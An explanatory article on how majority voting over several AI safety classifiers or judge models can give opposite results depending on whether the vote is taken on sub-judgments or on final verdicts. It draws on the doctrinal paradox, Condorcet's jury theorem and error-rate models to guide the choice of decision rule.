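# Combining AI classifiers by voting on sub-judgments

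## Two ways to combine several classifiers, and how they can disagree

Companies that run AI assistants often use classifiers to screen replies before users see them. A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a few categories, such as safe or unsafe. Several classifiers may disagree about the same reply, so the developer needs a way to combine their answers into one decision, usually a majority vote. If the decision depends on more than one question, the developer can take the vote on each question or on the final decision, and the two methods can produce different outcomes.

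Suppose that a reply may go to the user only if two statements are true of it: it holds no dangerous instructions (P), and it holds no private data (Q). Three classifiers answer yes or no to each. Every such answer is a sub-judgment. The overall decision, send or block, is the verdict, and the logic that leads from the sub-judgments to the verdict (here, "send only if both checks pass") is the decision rule. The answers come out like this:

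| | P: no dangerous instructions | Q: no private data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | yes | yes | send |
| Classifier 2 | yes | no | block |
| Classifier 3 | no | yes | block |
| Majority | yes | yes | block |

Under sub-judgment voting, the pipeline takes a majority on each question and then applies the decision rule to the winning answers. P and Q each pass 2 to 1, so the reply goes out. Under verdict voting, the pipeline applies the decision rule to each classifier's own answers to get that classifier's derived verdict, and then takes a majority of the verdicts. The reply stays blocked, 2 to 1. A case like this, where the two procedures give opposite results on the same votes, is a discursive dilemma. Sub-judgment voting has produced a false approval, an unsafe item that gets through, if the reply contains someone's home address, and verdict voting has produced a false refusal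 if the reply is harmless.

Under this decision rule, verdict voting can block a reply that sub-judgment voting sends, but not the reverse. Whenever two of the three classifiers would send the reply, those two have answered yes to both questions, so both questions have a yes majority and sub-judgment voting sends the reply too. Three classifiers can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 different ways, and 6 of these produce the dilemma, in which each question gets exactly one "no" and the two come from different classifiers. This proportion does not estimate how often the dilemma happens, because real votes are not spread evenly over the 64 patterns.

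### Classifiers, judge models and rubrics

Some classifiers are models trained for a single task. Others, called judge models, are general-purpose language models prompted with a rule or a list of criteria. Researchers use judge models to reduce the cost and variability of human evaluation, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of committees of these models. A panel can include both kinds of classifier. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a seven-member safety panel made up of two trained classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, and general-purpose models with safety prompts.

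The usual reason for using a panel is that a single judge's quirks all affect the result. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judge models, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Gemini was the harshest and disagreed with Claude on 22.1% of the judgments, so the benchmark would have failed more answers with Gemini alone than with Claude alone. Taking the majority of the three reduces the effect of one judge's strictness. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of varied smaller models was cheaper than one strong judge and showed less self-bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own output.

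Splitting a verdict into checks originated separately, in rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge assesses one at a time before a formula combines the results. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defines it as a set of pairs $(c_k, w_k)$, where each criterion $c_k$ is a single checkable statement about the response and $w_k$ is its weight. The judge model gives each criterion a score $s_k$ of 0 or 1. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for this kind of evaluation, contrasts these analytic rubrics with holistic ones, which assign one overall score.

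Sub-judgments mainly help the developer see what a verdict is based on. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a single number from a judge doesn't show its grounds, whereas people can inspect individual criteria. For the same reason, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) splits any criterion that joins several conditions with "and" into separate items, so that a pass or a fail has only one meaning. P and Q come from such a split. If the developer had asked only whether the reply was free of both dangerous instructions and private data, a "no" would not show which of the two the classifier had found.

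Rubrics often combine their criteria by a weighted sum, so a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result on another. The decision rule for P and Q does not allow this, so a reply full of private data is unacceptable even if it contains no dangerous instructions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses the same logic, in which breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole set.

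A developer with both a panel and a list of checks has to choose whether the panel votes on each check or on the final label, and existing systems differ. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* vote on each assertion separately. The seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* each label the whole item harmful or safe, and the majority label stands. The choice matters because panel members do not always agree, and the dilemma needs at least two dissenting answers. Fleiss' kappa for the seven-member panel was about 0.23, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

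### The three-judge court and the two names of the problem

Legal scholars found this problem decades before anyone built a panel of language models. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked how a court of several judges can decide well and consistently. In one of their examples, a defendant appeals a criminal conviction on the grounds that the police coerced the confession and that jury selection was improper. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, Judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and Judge C accepts neither. If the court votes on each complaint separately, both fail by 2 to 1 and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges would have reversed it. The case has the same structure as the assistant's reply, because a conviction may stand only if the trial passes both tests.

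The better-known version is a contract dispute, which Kornhauser and Sager (2004) set out again in *The Many as One*. A plaintiff wins if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both a contract and a breach, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no contract. Voting issue by issue makes the defendant liable, while voting on the case as a whole lets the defendant off, 2 to 1. The votes are the same as in the table above if P stands for the contract, Q for the breach and "send" for "liable". Later writers often credit this version to the 1986 article, but Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, traces it to a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager, and traces the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. The paradox is called "doctrinal"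 because legal doctrine supplies the decision rule.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that this problem can affect any group voting on connected propositions, not only courts, and in 2001 he introduced the term "discursive dilemma" for it (Endriss, 2016, *Judgment Aggregation*). *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) lists promotion committees, trusts and political parties among the groups that can face it, and adds an example that is worse than the contract case. Three employees of a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each condition passes by 2 to 1, so voting on the conditions separately approves the sacrifice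 even though every employee opposes it.

For the assistant, this is a false approval that no classifier would have made alone. If we add a third check, such as that the reply contains no defamatory claims (R), and each classifier objects on a different check, then every derived verdict is "block", but sub-judgment voting sends the reply because each check still passes by majority.

That result requires at least three checks. With only P and Q, three blocking classifiers must give at least three "no" answers between them, but each check can receive only one "no" and still pass by majority. A pipeline with three classifiers and two checks can therefore overrule two blocking classifiers, as in the running example, but never all three.

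A group might take a majority vote on every question, including the conclusion, as in the bottom row of the table, where the majority answers are yes for P, yes for Q and "block" for the verdict. Each classifier's own row follows the decision rule, but the majority row breaks it. List and Pettit concluded from such cases that a group sometimes cannot both follow the majority on every question, which they call individual responsiveness, and keep its answers consistent with each other, which they call collective rationality. They also proved that the problem extends well beyond simple majority voting.

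Mongin argues that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two procedures, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one set of majority answers, which can arise without labeling any proposition a premise or conclusion. Mongin acknowledges that most contributors to the field distinguish them less sharply, and the same pattern of votes produces both. A developer who must deliver one verdict per reply will mostly encounter the conflict between procedures. The contradiction appears in the logs if the pipeline records both the majority on each check and a separate majority vote on the verdict.

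### Why anyone expects a majority to be right

Kornhauser and Sager distinguish two reasons for holding a vote. Three children choosing between a film and miniature golf are expressing preferences, and the vote matters because the preferences are theirs. Three stewards ruling on whether one jockey cut off another are judging something outside themselves, and their votes matter only as a means of getting it right. Classifiers are like the stewards. They have no right to a say in the outcome, so using several is justified only if they are more accurate together than one would be alone.

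The standard argument that it does so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take an odd number $n$ of voters and a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Let each voter answer correctly with probability $p$, the voter's competence. The probability that the majority is correct is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where the sum runs over every number $k$ of correct voters that makes a majority, and $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways of choosing which $k$ voters those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the two assumptions. Competence must exceed one half and be the same for every voter, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. Given both, $P_n$ rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

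If three voters are each right with probability 0.8, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896, so the panel errs about half as often as a single member. With five such voters, the probability rises to 0.942. Kornhauser and Sager compare each vote to drawing a marble from a bag, where a white marble is a correct decision. If more than half the marbles are white, drawing more of them, and putting each back, makes it more likely that most of the draws are white.

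Both assumptions matter. At a competence of 0.4, a majority of three voters is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone. This can happen in practice because a classifier that is good on ordinary replies may fall below one half on replies that an attacker has designed to fool it. Voting can also reduce accuracy when the classifiers have unequal competence. If one is at 0.9 and two are at 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the developer would do better to use the strongest one alone.

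Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Three copies of one classifier always vote alike, so the majority's accuracy stays at 0.8 however many copies the developer adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or shared concepts, make voters go wrong together even if they never communicate. Language models share much of their training text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far real panels of judge models depart from the ideal of independent voting, and found that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its single best judge. The figure of 0.896 is therefore best read as what three classifiers could achieve if their errors were independent.

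Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem applies to only one question at a time, which can be P, Q, or the verdict. It supports majority voting at either level, so it cannot show which result to use when the two levels give different answers.

### What the disagreement does and does not settle

The discursive dilemma shows that the result can depend on the procedure, but it does not by itself show which procedure is right. In the running example, the table of votes does not show whether the reply actually contains private data.

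Both methods have arguments in their favour. Kornhauser and Sager found the outcome of issue-by-issue voting in the criminal appeal unfair, because two judges considered the trial defective and disagreed only about the defect. A safety engineer may well feel the same when voting by issue lets through a reply that two of three classifiers would have stopped. In favour of voting by issue, they observed that agreement on grounds helps a court treat similar cases alike. A pipeline that votes on sub-judgments has a similar advantage, because its verdict always follows from the recorded answers and a developer can therefore give the reason for any block. Verdict voting can stop a reply even when no single objection has a majority, which is awkward to explain to the person whose reply it was.

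Kornhauser and Sager later challenged both positions with a case about car emissions. Three policymakers vote on whether warming is coming and whether new technology will avert it, and their yes-or-no answers form a paradoxical pattern. Kornhauser and Sager then attach degrees of confidence to the answers. Depending on the numbers they choose, either the vote on the policy as a whole or the vote on the separate questions looks better supported by the evidence, even though the yes-or-no answers stay the same. They concluded that sweeping claims for either method are suspect. A yes-or-no vote discards the voter's confidence, which may be the most useful information the voter has in a close case.

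Kornhauser and Sager proposed in a 1993 article that judges who run into the paradox should confront it openly and decide together which method will control the case, a decision they called a "metavote". Classifiers don't hold such a discussion, so someone has to choose whether to combine their sub-judgments or their final answers before the first reply arrives. It makes sense to base that choice on how often each procedure errs and in which direction.

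## Writing down how the sub-judgments decide the verdict

Sub-judgment voting can err towards sending or towards blocking, depending on the decision rule. Under "send only if both checks pass", it leans towards sending. Under some other common rules it leans towards blocking, and with a scored rubric it can lean either way. The same votes can produce a false approval under one rule and a false refusal under another, so a developer has to write the rule down before comparing the two procedures.

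### Block if any rule is broken

Many safety policies are lists of prohibitions in which one violation is enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) treats a response as unsafe if it is of high severity in at least one category, such as misinformation, self-harm, or violence and hate. The assistant's rule has the same form, since sending a reply only if every check passes means blocking it if any check fails. With the check for defamatory claims added, the case in which every classifier has a different objection looks like this:

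| | Dangerous instructions? | Private data? | Defamatory claims? | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | yes | no | no | block |
| Classifier 2 | no | yes | no | block |
| Classifier 3 | no | no | yes | block |
| Majority | no | no | no | block |

Sub-judgment voting finds no violation and sends a reply that every classifier would block.

With only three rules, sub-judgment voting can overrule a unanimous panel of any odd size $n \ge 3$. A violation loses the vote if at most $(n-1)/2$ classifiers flag it, so three rules can receive $3(n-1)/2$ flags between them without any rule getting a majority. That number is at least $n$, so every classifier can flag a violation even though the vote finds none.

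The opposite conflict is still impossible with any number of checks. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) makes this point for two questions. Compared with verdict voting, sub-judgment voting can therefore only add false approvals and remove false refusals.

Theorists disagree about how bad it is to overrule a unanimous group. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) lists this among the formal defects of sub-judgment voting, which it calls the premise-based procedure. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, the economist Nehring (2005) describes a court whose three judges would all deny damages, each because of a different condition for liability, yet the court awards them. Nehring considers this hard to defend when group members share an interest in the outcome, and easier to defend when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges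 do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, goes further and argues that agreement on a conclusion has no normative force if people hold it for different reasons.

Both arguments concern people with preferences or duties. For classifiers, how strongly a lone flag indicates a real violation depends on their error rates. Suppose each of three classifiers detects 60% of real violations of a rule and wrongly flags 1% of innocent replies, independently of the others. Then 28.8% of replies that break the rule and 2.9% of those that don't get exactly one flag, so a lone flag raises the odds of a violation about tenfold. If the classifiers detect 80% of violations but also flag 20% of innocent replies, the figures are 9.6% and 38.4%, and a lone flag makes a violation less likely than it was before the vote. Discounting scattered objections, as Mongin does, would therefore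 suit the second set of classifiers, but with the first set it would risk missing real violations.

Classifiers can also flag different labels when they have all detected the same fault. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests detecting that a post breaks some rule separately from naming the rule, and one of its datasets has 41 policy labels. If a reply contains a home address and each of three classifiers must name a single rule, one may answer "private data", another "harassment" and the third "stalking". Each label then gets only one vote, so the reply is sent with the address in it. For a rule of this form, Nehring shows that raising the share of votes needed to pass each check, to more than two thirds when there are three checks, would ensure that a reply is blocked whenever every classifier would block it.

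### Block only if every condition holds

Some policies block a reply only when several conditions are met. For example, a question about toxic gases may come from a chemistry student, so a developer might block the reply only if the topic is dangerous and the user's intent is harmful.

| | Dangerous topic? | Harmful intent? | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | yes | yes | block |
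| Classifier 2 | yes | no | send |
| Classifier 3 | no | yes | send |
| Majority | yes | yes | send |

The answers follow the same pattern as in the contract case, but here two "yes" answers lead to a block. Sub-judgment voting therefore blocks the reply even though two of the three classifiers would send it. If the user is a student, this is a false refusal. Under this rule, sub-judgment voting blocks everything that verdict voting blocks, and sometimes more. If the rule had a third condition, such as that the reply gives practical help, sub-judgment voting could block a reply that all three classifiers would send, just as Nehring's court awards damages that every judge would deny.

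In both forms, sub-judgment voting favours the outcome that requires every condition to hold. That outcome is "send" when every check must pass, and "block" when every ground for blocking must be present. Sub-judgment voting favours it because a different majority can accept each condition, whereas verdict voting requires a single majority to accept all of them.

Rules with exceptions belong here too. "Block dangerous instructions unless the context is educational" means "block if the instructions are dangerous and the context is not educational", so sub-judgment voting again leans towards blocking. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, makes this kind of structure explicit. It breaks each policy into small rules about content, context or justification and records the relations between them, such as gating, where one rule must be satisfied before another applies.

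A judge model that reads the whole policy at once may handle an exception badly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning, as three annotators confirmed, and compared four judge models' verdicts before and after. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt did. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite was moving an exception from the middle of the text to a section at the front. A developer could instead ask the model about the exception as a separate question and apply the "unless" in ordinary code, although Weng and colleagues did not test this.

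Real policies often mix the two forms, and sub-judgment voting can then err in either direction. Take the rule "block if the reply holds private data, or if the topic is dangerous and the intent is harmful". Suppose one classifier flags only private data, another flags both the topic and the intent, and the third flags nothing. The first two classifiers' answers each lead to "block", but no question has a majority, so sub-judgment voting sends the reply. If no classifier flags private data and the other answers are those in the table above, sub-judgment voting blocks a reply that most of the panel would send.

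### A weighted rubric with a pass mark

Scored rubrics replace "and" and "or" with addition. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, describe an open-source framework in which experts write the criteria for a task, give each one a weight and set a pass mark. A panel of judge models $J_i$ votes on criterion $i$, with $v_{ij} = 1$ if judge $j$ passes it and 0 otherwise. The panel's decision on the criterion is

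$$\hat{v}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j \in J_i} v_{ij} > \dfrac{|J_i|}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a criterion needs a strict majority, and a tie fails it. The score is the weighted sum of these decisions, and the item passes if the score reaches the pass mark $\tau$:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \hat{v}_i, \qquad \text{pass if } S \geq \tau$$

This is sub-judgment voting with a sum as its decision rule. The framework weights criteria from 0 to 100, but a scale of 0 to 1 makes the arithmetic simpler. For example, a rubric might have five criteria worth 0.2 each and a pass mark of 0.6.

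| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.4 | fail |
| Judge 2 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.4 | fail |
| Judge 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.0 | pass |
| Majority on each criterion | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.8 | pass |

Voting on sub-judgments gives the item 0.8, a clear pass, even though two of the three judges score it 0.4 and would fail it. Judge 3, the most generous, forms a majority with Judge 1 on two criteria and with Judge 2 on two others. Averaging the three scores gives exactly 0.6, so the item would barely pass by that method, but it would fail by a vote on verdicts.

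Voting on each criterion can also wrongly fail an item that most judges would pass. If one judge passes criteria 1, 2 and 3, another passes 3, 4 and 5, and the third passes none, only criterion 3 has a majority. The item scores 0.2 and fails, although two of the three judges gave it a passing score of 0.6.

Taking a majority vote on each criterion can reverse even a unanimous verdict, in either direction. If each judge passes a different pair from the first three criteria, all three judges score the item 0.4 and would fail it. But criteria 1, 2 and 3 each get two votes, so the item passes with 0.6. If every judge instead passes criteria 1 and 2 plus one that no other judge passes, all three score the item 0.6 and would pass it. But only criteria 1 and 2 get a majority, so the item fails with 0.4.

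Changing the number of votes that a criterion needs does not fix this. When three of five equal criteria must pass, under Nehring's conditions the required share of votes must average at least two thirds to protect a unanimous "fail" and at most one third to protect a unanimous "pass", so no setting protects both. Nehring proved more generally that, for any rule of the form "at least $L$ of $K$ criteria" with $K$ at least 4 and $L$ strictly between 1 and $K$, every method that decides criterion by criterion can overturn a unanimous verdict unless it copies one judge. The rubric becomes a simpler rule at the two extremes. With a pass mark of 1.0, every criterion must pass, and with a mark that any single criterion can reach, an item fails only if all of them fail.

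Nehring's result does not cover the "two out of three" rule, because majority voting on each of the three criteria cannot overturn a unanimous panel under that rule. It can still overrule most of the panel. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, discusses this case as the Ostrogorski paradox, named after a political writer who criticised voting by party in 1902. For example, five judges might assess an item that must meet two of three criteria to pass. Three judges each pass it on a different single criterion, and the other two pass it on all three. Each criterion wins 3 to 2, so the item passes on every criterion even though three of the five judges would fail it.

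Conflicts of this kind require close votes, which are common in some panels. Looram and colleagues ran their framework on 75 mostly scientific and technical tasks, with one panel of five large open-weight judge models and another of five small ones. On average, the large models split 3 to 2 on 8.9% of criterion decisions and the small ones on 30.7%. The two panels reached the same majority decision on about 84% of criteria. Their differences often didn't affect the total scores, and 70% to 87% of tasks received the same score from both panels, depending on the system under test. But in one run, the panels' scores for a single task differed by as much as the full 100 points. The experiment varied the judges but not the level at which they voted, so it shows how often votes are close enough for a dilemma but not how often one occurs.

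Grandi also identifies the logical feature these rules share. Majority answers are certain to respect a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a set of conditions that each link at most two statements. "If P and Q, then send" links three. The number of questions matters as well as the logic that joins them, because when a single question settles the verdict, there are only two statements and the majority answers cannot break the rule.

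### Splitting and merging questions

In the running example, the pipeline sends the reply because P and Q each pass 2 to 1. If the developer merges them into one question, whether the reply is free of both dangerous instructions and private data, and the classifiers answer consistently with their earlier sub-judgments, one outputs yes and two output no, so the pipeline blocks the reply. Once a developer has merged all the questions into one, sub-judgment voting and verdict voting are the same procedure.

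*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) shows how someone could exploit this. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of the three members disagree. The chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would lead to inflation. One dissenter answers no to the first and the other answers no to the second, so the board answers yes to both, 2 to 1. Together, those answers imply that prices will rise.

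The same thing can happen to a safety policy without anyone intending it. Suppose three classifiers all find private data in a reply, but one finds a street address, another a phone number and the third a passport number. If they vote on a single question about private data, they block the reply 3 to 0. If the developer has split that question into three to get more detailed logs, they vote 2 to 1 against finding each kind of data, and the reply goes out. Dividing a prohibition into narrower ones can only make sub-judgment voting more lenient when the rule is "block if any rule is broken". Dividing a condition into parts that must all be present can only make it stricter when the rule is "block only if every condition holds". A team under pressure to reduce refusals could therefore do so by subdividing its categories, without changing the policy or the classifiers.

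Splitting a criterion also changes scores when there is only one judge. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) considers what happens in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with criteria that physicians wrote and vetted, when a criterion worth $P$ points becomes $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ each. If the original required all of its parts, splitting should raise scores, because a response can now earn partial credit. If any one part was enough, splitting should lower scores, because a response that meets only one part now earns $P/N$ points instead of $P$. The predictions reverse for criteria that deduct points.

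*Rubricon* (2026) also advises splitting most criteria that contain "and", except when the parts are worthless alone. For example, when a question asks for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, one criterion covers both latitude and longitude. In a safety policy, two findings can similarly share a question if they point to the same harm. An address and a phone number both expose a person, so they belong in one question. There is good reason to ask about dangerous instructions and private data separately, because they harm different people in different ways.

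Dietrich and List (2026) warn in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the result of sub-judgment voting is sensitive to which questions the group votes on. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Multiplying the median estimates of the first two quantities gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median of the experts' own GDP estimates is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List see no problem in choosing the questions when there is a clear criterion for what depends on what, but they see more difficulty in systems such as the climate, where everything affects everything else. A written safety policy usually supplies that criterion, because its verdict depends on the listed violations and not the other way round.

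### Drafting the rule

The developer can start by listing yes-or-no questions that a classifier can answer from the material it is given. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which uses language models to generate rubrics, requires every final criterion to contain exactly one requirement that a response can fail independently of the others. If a question is vague, each judge may apply its own policy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models whether AI-written advice in fields such as finance was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly did not mark it unsafe.

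The next step is to state the logic in full, with every "and", "or" and "unless", and any weights and pass mark, because the questions alone don't determine the verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, had their judges answer six questions about each response, including whether it refused the request and whether it was helpful. A response that refuses a harmful request gets a "yes" for refusal and probably a "no" for helpfulness, and someone has to decide whether that combination is a pass.

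The rule also has to cover ties and missing votes. Looram and colleagues drop the vote of any judge that returns no usable answer, so a panel of five could be left with four votes and tie. Under "ties fail", the outcome then depends on how the question is worded. If the judges are asked whether a reply is free of private data, a 2–2 tie fails the check and the pipeline blocks the reply, but if they are asked whether it contains private data, the same tie means the reply isn't flagged and goes out.

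Next to the logic, the developer should note which error is dangerous and which error voting on sub-judgments makes more likely. For the assistant, the dangerous error is a false approval, because a home address can't be taken back once a stranger has read it. Under the rule "block if any check fails", voting on sub-judgments leans towards false approvals, so a simple majority on each check is a risky default. Under the rule about topic and intent, it leans towards false refusals. A developer might accept those for questions about nerve agents, but they would be a serious fault in an assistant for nurses who ask about overdoses.

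The last step is to check for overlapping and missing questions. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* warns that overlap in a scored rubric makes one fault count twice. With five criteria worth 0.2 each, a fault that fails two criteria lowers the score by 0.4. In a list of prohibitions, overlap does little harm if classifiers can flag several rules, but it splits the vote if each classifier may name only one.

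To find missing questions, the developer can collect replies that people have judged unsafe, have someone answer every question about them correctly by hand, and apply the rule to the answers. If a policy covered only misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate, the correct answer to every question about a reply that gave out a private address would be "no violation". The pipeline would therefore send the reply at either level of voting, however accurate its classifiers were.

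## Choosing the level of the vote by its error rates

Under "send only if both checks pass", sub-judgment voting sends every reply that verdict voting sends, plus some others. Some of the extra replies are harmless and some are not, so the developer needs to know how many of each to expect. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, built a simple probability model for calculating this for a panel of any odd size.

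### A model of the vote

In the model, an odd number $n$ of voters each judge P and Q. Every voter has the same competence on both questions, a value between one half and 1 that Alabert and Farré write as $\theta$. The voters err independently of one another, and a voter's answer on P doesn't influence the same voter's answer on Q. The model covers only derived verdicts, so it leaves out classifiers that give their verdicts directly and might not follow their own sub-judgments.

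Four numbers are then enough to describe any vote:

| | Q: yes | Q: no |
|---|---|---|
| P: yes | $x$ | $y$ |
| P: no | $z$ | $t$ |

For the assistant, $x$ classifiers clear the reply for sending, $y$ flag only private data, $z$ flag only dangerous instructions, and $t$ flag both. Alabert and Farré compare three ways of turning these counts into a decision, two familiar ones and one they devised.

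| Rule | Sends the reply if |
|---|---|
| Issue by issue (sub-judgment voting) | $x+y > z+t$ and $x+z > y+t$ |
| Path by path | $x > z+t$ and $x > y+t$ |
| Case by case (verdict voting) | $x > y+z+t$ |

Path by path sends the reply if the classifiers that accept both P and Q outnumber those that reject P and also outnumber those that reject Q. Suppose that seven classifiers split into $x=3$, $y=2$, $z=2$ and $t=0$. Verdict voting blocks the reply because only three of the seven would send it. Path by path sends it because only two reject P and only two reject Q. Sub-judgment voting also sends it, by 5 to 2 on each question. If the split is $x=1$, $y=3$, $z=3$ and $t=0$, only sub-judgment voting sends the reply.

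The conditions get easier to meet from the bottom of the table to the top. If $x$ is larger than $y+z+t$, it is also larger than $z+t$ and $y+t$, and adding $y$ or $z$ to the left-hand side can only make the inequality easier to satisfy. With three or five voters, path-by-path voting and verdict voting always agree, so the new rule can change the result only for panels of seven or more.

Miyashita points out in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (2017) that the direction of the difference between sub-judgment voting and verdict voting doesn't depend on the probabilities, so it holds even for classifiers that share their mistakes. The model's assumptions are needed to calculate the size of the difference, which does depend on the probabilities.

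### Three classifiers and two checks

If three classifiers each have a competence of 0.8, a majority of them is right on any one question with probability 0.896, as calculated earlier. Sub-judgment voting sends a safe reply when the majority is right on both questions, which has probability 0.896² = 0.803. Under verdict voting, a classifier votes to send a safe reply only if it is right on both questions, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. At least two of the three do so with probability 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³ = 0.705.

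If a reply contains private data but no dangerous instructions, sub-judgment voting sends it when the majority is right about P and wrong about Q, which has probability 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.093. A single classifier would send it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so verdict voting has a false approval rate of 0.069 in this case.

| The reply | Sent by sub-judgment voting | Sent by verdict voting | Difference |
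|---|---|---|---|
| is safe | 80.28% | 70.45% | 9.83 points |
| fails one check | 9.32% | 6.86% | 2.46 points |
| fails both checks | 1.08% | 0.47% | 0.61 points |

Such percentages are easy to misread because safe replies are usually far more common than unsafe ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 replies are unsafe and that each unsafe reply fails one check. Switching from sub-judgment voting to verdict voting then stops two or three more unsafe replies and blocks 973 more safe ones, which is 396 extra false refusals for each false approval avoided.

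Whether the trade is worth making depends on the costs. With three classifiers the two procedures disagree only on the pattern of the running example, which can arise in six ways: one classifier accepts both P and Q, and each of the others objects to a different check. If the reply is safe, the pattern has probability

$$6 \cdot \theta^2 \cdot \theta(1-\theta) \cdot \theta(1-\theta) = 6\,\theta^4(1-\theta)^2$$

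and if the reply fails only the check for private data, it has probability

$$6 \cdot \theta(1-\theta) \cdot \theta^2 \cdot (1-\theta)^2 = 6\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^3$$

The first is larger than the second by a factor of $\theta/(1-\theta)$. Let $u$ be the share of replies that are unsafe, and let $C$ be the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false refusal. If all unsafe replies fail exactly one check, verdict voting has the lower expected cost when

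$$C \cdot \frac{u}{1-u} > \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

At a competence of 0.8, the right-hand side is 4. If 1% of replies are unsafe, verdict voting is the better choice only when a false approval is more than 396 times as bad as a false refusal. If 10% are unsafe, the threshold is 36 times. For replies that fail both checks, the right-hand side is squared to 16.

In the disputed pattern, the panel votes 2 to 1 that P holds. P does hold whether the reply is safe or merely contains private data, so only the 2 to 1 vote that Q holds helps to tell the two cases apart. In that vote, one yes cancels the no, and the other yes multiplies the odds that Q is true by $\theta/(1-\theta)$. The cost ratio needed to justify verdict voting therefore rises with the classifiers' competence. At a competence of 0.9, the right-hand side of the formula is 9, and with 1% of replies unsafe the cost ratio has to exceed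 891.

### Larger panels and unequal weights

Alabert and Farré score each rule by a weighted sum of its two error rates, with weight $w$ on false approvals and $1-w$ on false refusals. They calculate the false approval rate for items that fail exactly one check, because those are the most likely to be wrongly approved. Their main theorem is that, with equal weights, issue by issue scores better than the other two rules for every odd panel of at least three voters and every competence above one half. With seven or more voters, path by path also scores better than case by case.

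Their proof compares the patterns of votes one at a time. Whenever issue by issue sends a reply that another rule would block, the yes votes on Q outnumber the no votes by some margin $d$. That pattern is more probable for a safe reply than for one that fails only Q, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{d}$$

When the number of voters is odd, $d$ is at least 1, so the factor is greater than 1 and every disputed pattern adds more correct approvals than false ones.

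The weights apply to error rates, so if 1% of replies are unsafe, equal weights make one false approval count as much as 99 false refusals. The theorem therefore implies that sub-judgment voting is better even for a developer who takes false approvals quite seriously. It is also better if false refusals carry the greater weight.

If false approvals carry the greater weight, any of the three rules can be the best. Alabert and Farré prove that sub-judgment voting still wins whenever the competence $\theta$ is greater than $w$. With three voters, verdict voting overtakes it exactly at $w = \theta$, which is the break-even formula with $w/(1-w)$ in place of $C \cdot u/(1-u)$. Larger panels switch later, because the margin on a disputed question can be wider than a single vote. From Alabert and Farré's figures for eleven voters, the switch comes when $C \cdot u/(1-u)$ reaches about 2.6 at a competence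 of 0.6, 11 at 0.75 and 64 at 0.9, compared with 1.5, 3 and 9 for three voters.

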